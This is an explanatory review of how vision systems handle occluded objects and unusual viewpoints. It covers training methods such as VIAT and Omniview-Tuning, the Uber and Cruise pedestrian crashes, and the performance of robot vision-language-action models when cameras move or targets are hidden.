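When an object moves behind leaves, different parts of it show through the gaps at different times. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers, 2026) uses this to recover real pixels instead of generating plausible ones. The program shifts the frames so that the object stays in one place, then averages them.

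If leaves cover a given point on the object in 90% of the frames, the average at that point is

0.1 · x + 0.9 · ō,

where x is the object's brightness and ō is the average brightness of the leaves in front of it. The leaves differ from frame to frame, so their average is nearly the same everywhere and the object appears as a faint but readable pattern. To find the right shift, the program looks for the one that gives the averaged picture the most contrast, because a wrong shift blurs the object.

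In simulated videos, a flat cartoon ape moved in a straight line behind random triangles. About 90% of the ape was hidden in each frame, but about 26 frames together showed 84% of it. Classifying an average of the frames instead of a single frame reduced errors by 68%. The program also worked on some real videos, but it requires the object or the camera to move, so it can't help with a single photograph.

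### Training on the worst views

For unusual viewpoints, the most direct repair is to find the views that a network mislabels and train on them. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with 30 objects, and the benefit hardly extended to new ones. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* uses a larger collection and a broader search. Its method, called VIAT, solves a problem with two nested parts:

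min_W Σ_i max_(p_i) { E_(p_i)[L(W, v)] + λ · H(p_i) }.

The inner part of VIAT keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for a distribution over views of each object for which the loss is high. This search resembles ViewFool, by Dong and colleagues, including the entropy term that keeps the views varied. ViewFool looked for one region of bad views per object, but an object often has several, so VIAT allows up to 15. The outer part draws pictures from these regions, mixes them with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

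Repeating the full search after every adjustment would take too long, so after the first round the program updates the search for only one object per class at a time. It also shares bad views among objects of the same class, because the angles that cause errors for one sofa tend to cause errors for others.

The researchers made 1,000 rendered objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and kept one per class for testing. They compared VIAT with adding usual or random views of the same training objects:

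| Training pictures | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, searched views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, searched views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With usual views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| With VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. The improvement extended to new objects, but only from classes in the training set. Adding rendered images from usual viewpoints to the training data also helped, so part of the improvement comes from familiarity with rendered images. Random viewpoints helped more, and viewpoints found by search helped most, which supports the idea that a lack of suitable training views causes many of the errors.

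The gains were much smaller on real photographs. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D's videos of everyday objects. Among other multi-view collections, its largest gain was on MIRO, from 57.4% to 65.9%. Photographs may contain few of the searched views, which are the hardest that a program can find. ObjectNet's unfamiliar rooms and clutter also remain a problem for a network that has learned only about viewpoint.

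### Making the features of different views agree

In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to CLIP and related networks. They collected 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects, including rendered models and frames from real videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it too misnamed objects seen from unusual angles, so the researchers had to tell it what each object was.

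In place of VIAT's search through all possible camera positions, their program compares the existing pictures of an object. It computes the features z_j of each view and a weighted average c of all of them, then picks the five views whose features are farthest from c. Training lowers

L_caption + λ · Σ_j d(z_j, c),

where L_caption is low when pictures match their captions, d is the distance between two sets of features, and the sum covers the five outlying views. In full, the method ignores distances that are already small enough. It also freezes most of the network and trains only a few million added weights, to preserve what the network already knows.

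The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on a large OpenCLIP network, an open version of CLIP. Training on the new pictures and captions alone raised average accuracy on four viewpoint tests from 53.4% to 56.0%. The complete method reached 62.3%, and most of the further gain came from making the features agree across views of the same object. Adding the missing views helped less than making their features agree, which fits the idea that networks don't readily apply what they learn about one view to another.

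Choosing outlying views instead of random ones made little difference. A smaller network scored 52.6% on the viewpoint tests with outlying views and 51.5% or 51.9% with random ones. The views VIAT found by search had a much larger advantage over random ones, but VIAT trained on only 900 objects, and its main test also consisted of views found by search.

The averages conceal some large losses and differences between networks. These are the accuracies before and after Omniview-Tuning for a small and a large OpenCLIP network and a large MetaCLIP, a version trained on different data:

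| Test | Small OpenCLIP | Large OpenCLIP | Large MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and the like) | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |
| ImageNet-V+ (rendered, searched views) | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
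| OOD-CV (real photographs, unusual poses) | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO (objects from many sides) | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |

The small OpenCLIP network lost more than 10 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. It gained slightly on ImageNet, but the training data included ImageNet photographs, so this gain is not evidence that its general ability was intact.

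Both OpenCLIP networks improved on OOD-CV and MIRO, which shows that the benefit extended to objects outside the training collections. The large MetaCLIP, initially the strongest of the three networks, became slightly worse on both tests. Its large gain on ImageNet-V+ is weaker evidence of a benefit on new objects, because that test may overlap with the training data. ImageNet-V+ uses 1,000 rendered objects from 100 classes, and the training data included a collection from the VIAT project with the same number of objects and classes.

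The results were similar when Ruan and colleagues used a retrained CLIP as the visual part of LLaVA, a vision-language model. The larger of the two LLaVA models they tested named the object correctly in 26.4% of its descriptions of ImageNet-V+ pictures, up from 21.2%. On the real photographs of unusual poses, the figure fell slightly, from 48.6% to 48.2%.

### Building in rotation symmetry

Researchers can also design a network whose answer can't change when the picture rotates, so that it doesn't have to learn about rotation from examples. One way is to apply every filter at several angles, such as 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and combine the responses so that their order doesn't matter. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees then only rearranges the responses, and the combined result stays the same. Similarly, the network tested by Perin and Deny averaged over the image, so its answer didn't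 change under shifts that weren't in its training data.

A designer can require a network to give a picture the same label after the object is turned about the line of sight, because such a turn only rearranges the picture. If I is the original picture and g is the turn, the same pixel operation T_g produces the new picture, T_g(I), whatever the object is.

No operation on a picture alone can produce the view of an object after it turns in depth. Two cabinets with identical fronts but different backs, for example, look the same from the front but different after half a turn. A designer can't write symmetry under such turns into the filters, so VIAT relies on training pictures. This is also why most earlier work on built-in symmetry dealt with shifts, flips, changes of size and rotations within the picture.

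Even a network that completely ignored rotation within the picture plane would leave the hardest cases unsolved, since Abbas and Deny found the most errors when they turned objects by 90 degrees in depth. It would also be less accurate on ordinary pictures, because which way up something is can be useful evidence, as when telling a 6 from a 9.

A network can have symmetry in depth once it receives three-dimensional positions, as the transformers trained on point clouds did. With a single photograph, it would first have to estimate the object's shape, and errors in that estimate would carry over to the label. Lilova and colleagues, who tested how stable features are when the camera moves, likewise expect progress to require training methods or designs that explicitly account for three dimensions.

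## Evidence from vehicles and robots

A crash is good evidence of a recognition failure only if the vehicle would have acted differently had it identified the object correctly. This is hard to establish because a self-driving system also has to locate each object, predict its path and choose a response, often with a person supervising. Two crashes involving pedestrians come closest to meeting this standard, because investigators published detailed accounts of what the systems had recorded.

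### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published this record of its labels:

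| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
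| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The label affected the path the system predicted for an object. The system normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position can't show that someone is walking across the road, so each new label removed the evidence that the woman was crossing.

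A correct prediction even 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have left enough time to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres if the brakes respond at once. Based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds, but only 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the system first predicted a collision.

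The crash also depended on several other failures. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Once the system recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for a second, as designed, to prevent needless hard stops after false alarms. Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The NTSB also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

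The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators describe this as a design decision, though it resembles the reliance on context that networks learn from photographs. Because she wasn't hidden behind anything and the recorded labels came from radar and lidar, the crash is weak evidence about how well a network recognises a partly covered person in an image. It is better evidence that unstable labels can do harm even when the sensors keep detecting the object.

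Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This fix could help even if the labels were no more accurate.

### A pedestrian under a car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped briefly, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

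The system had consistently labelled and tracked the woman as a pedestrian while she was walking. The labelling and tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, and the last correct label came about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car struck her. This is consistent with networks' difficulty with unusual poses, since she was tumbling and then lying face down. But she was also moving abruptly and at times partly hidden, so we can't tell from this crash which of these factors disrupted the labels.

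Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the first collision. To stop in time, it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It began sending steering and braking commands 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead.

The car's next action depended on where the system located her. Just before impact, the lidar sensors had a view of only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The system was not tracking her position accurately and recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. That triggered a move to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the system did not accept its position as a stopping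 place.

Her feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side. The system briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them after the impact. The car finally stopped because one wheel had turned a different amount from the others, which the system treated as a fault.

The car drove on because it got the person's position wrong. According to Exponent's analysis, its failure to recognise her as a person did not affect its response, because after a collision the system treated every non-vehicle object in the same way as a pedestrian. Occlusion contributed by hiding most of her from the lidar, and the system made no effective use of the camera that still had a view of her legs.

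### More sensors and more frames

The two crashes show different benefits of having several sensors. In Tempe the difficulty was darkness. Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they depend less on street lighting than cameras do. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she first appears in the dashcam video about 2 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was roughly 38 metres away and already slightly too close to stop within its braking limits. However, the NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the video suggests.

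Lidar helps much less when a solid object blocks the view, because the object blocks the laser light too. In San Francisco, another camera in a different place provided the useful additional view. Extra sensors reduce dependence on one image only if at least one of them has a clear view and the system uses what it detects.

Video can help in a similar way, since a person hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. But consecutive frames are nearly the same picture, so misses tend to repeat. If misses were independent, a detector that missed someone in 30% of frames would miss that person in five consecutive frames only 0.24% of the time. The Tempe system recorded the woman for more than five seconds without ever labeling her correctly, and it lost much of the benefit of repeated observations by discarding her earlier positions.

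### An overturned truck in Taiwan

The 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan seems to match the tests with rotated objects more closely. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes traffic-camera footage of a Model 3 approaching a truck lying across a motorway, while another vehicle slows and drives around it. A detector trained mostly on upright trucks might well miss one on its side, just as classifiers mislabelled rendered fire engines in odd poses.

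The evidence that the car's software was in control is weak. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that, according to a preliminary police account, the driver said Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on and the car was travelling at about 110 km/h. Without an official finding based on the car's data, nobody can tell from these reports whether the system missed the truck, detected it but didn't brake, or wasn't in use.

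A driver's statement isn't enough to show that self-driving software caused a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

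### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Recent US investigations cover perception problems, but none of those described here isolates occlusion or viewpoint. The largest one involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in its investigation of how the system handles fog, glare and other poor visibility. It suspects that the software fails to detect that its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver properly. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, and was still requesting data in July, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows.

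Fog and glare degrade all or much of the image, so these crashes have more in common with tests of blur and noise than with a pedestrian behind a parked car. They are relevant here because Tesla FSD has no radar or lidar, and so no other kind of distance sensor to use when every camera has a poor view. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA's description of the system as relying exclusively on cameras, and adds that it previously used radar as well.

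The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation, opened in May 2026, into 16 crashes in Texas. Some of Avride's vehicles hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane, partly blocking the road but not the camera. The software may have failed to detect these objects, or it may have detected them and misjudged the gap. The company's August recall concerned unsafe lane changes and merging, so it doesn't establish which happened.

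In November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether a software recall had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the correction was fully in place. These incidents may not involve the same failure as the classifiers that mislabelled rendered school buses, because a robotaxi could recognise a bus and still fail to detect its stop arm or obey the rule about stopping.

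### Robots with a moved camera

Robot experiments can separate some of these steps, because researchers can repeat a task while changing only the camera or what it can see. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests on LIBERO-Plus, an extended version of LIBERO, changing the camera's viewpoint cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

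The models may still have recognised the objects despite such a fall. Heo and colleagues found that moving a camera on the robot's wrist by only 3 centimetres could halve the success rate, though a shift that small should barely change how most objects look. When they moved a camera in tests with a real arm, the robot still reached the area around the right object or destination, so it had evidently identified roughly where to go, but it then failed to grasp or place the object precisely.

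*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even sharper fall in simulation. A model called π0, trained with one camera position, succeeded in 65.3% of attempts from that position and 6.3% after the camera turned by 15 degrees around the robot, though the scene was still fully visible. Li, Jiang and colleagues argue that the model had memorised how positions in the image correspond to arm movements, and that turning the camera makes this correspondence wrong.

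A robot that recognises a cup correctly can still fail to grasp it. If the robot has to reach 20 centimetres and moves its hand in a direction that is wrong by 15 degrees, the hand ends up about 5 centimetres from the cup and misses it.

To prevent this, Li, Jiang and colleagues built CamVLA, which predicts the movement from the camera's point of view and separately estimates how the camera is turned relative to the robot. If Δc is the predicted movement in the camera's coordinates and R is the estimated rotation, the movement in the robot's coordinates is

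Δb = R · Δc.

The method needs no measurement of the camera's position. In simulation, with training views 15 degrees apart, it raised π0's average success on the views in between from 33.2% to 51.4%. The averages on a real arm, over five household tasks, were:

| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
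| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped at every angle, including the original one, so only part of its advantage comes from handling a turned camera. With CamVLA, π0 still lost about 50 percentage points between 0 and 15 degrees, compared with 47 without it. The gains support the explanation that these models fail to distinguish the camera's coordinates from the robot's, but much of the loss remains unexplained.

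Heo and colleagues instead changed the picture and left the robot's model alone. A second network redraws each camera image as it would look from the camera position used in training, fast enough for the robot to act on it. They tested this in LIBERO by moving the camera that faces the robot by small, medium or large amounts, while the wrist camera stayed in place:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
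|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2% | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with redrawn images | 95.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| π0.5 | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 trained on additional views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| π0.5 with redrawn images | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

Redrawing the new camera's images from the old camera's position more than doubled π0.5's success rate after large camera movements. The robot's model was unchanged, so it still had the skills for the task and lacked only a familiar view. However, the method requires the positions of both cameras and depends on the quality of the redrawn images. On the longest tasks, a redrawing network without extra training on simulated scenes reduced average success from 49.0% to 33.2%.

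Training on additional views worked nearly as well when it covered all the tasks. When Heo and colleagues trained on additional views of only one of the ten longest tasks, success from new views fell on the other nine. Transfer between classes was similarly poor in the experiments with handwritten characters.

### Objects hidden from a robot

A hidden object creates a different problem, because correcting the coordinates can't restore missing information. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on 2,000 simulated tasks in which an extra object stood between the main camera and the thing the robot had to move, its destination, or both. It included only tasks that the arm could still complete by repeating the original demonstration, so the extra object didn't make success physically impossible.

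Occlusion was often severe. In the quarter of tasks with the most occlusion, at least 80% of the target's visible area was covered. These are the success rates without a wrist camera:

| Model | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Object to move hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
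| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

Hiding the object to be moved did far more harm than hiding its destination. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot needs to know an object's precise position to grasp it, but can often put something into a bowl without knowing exactly where the bowl's edges are. The instruction already names the object, so the robot's main difficulty is probably finding it and judging its position.

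The extra object might also have confused the models simply by being in the scene. Placing it beside the target, without covering anything, would have tested this. The wrist camera results are a partial test, because the extra object was still present. Adding that camera's view raised success by 2 to 8 percentage points on the original tasks and by 22 to 46 points on the occluded ones, so missing information accounts for much of the loss.

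For robots without a wrist camera, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to generate that camera's view from the main image before choosing a movement. It succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks, 8 percentage points more than UniVLA, the next-best model. With a real wrist view instead, it succeeded in 74.0%. The generated view is only a guess at what the occluder hides, and the researchers warn that it may be wrong when little of the target is visible. When both the object and its destination were hidden, the model still failed in nearly two-thirds of the tasks.
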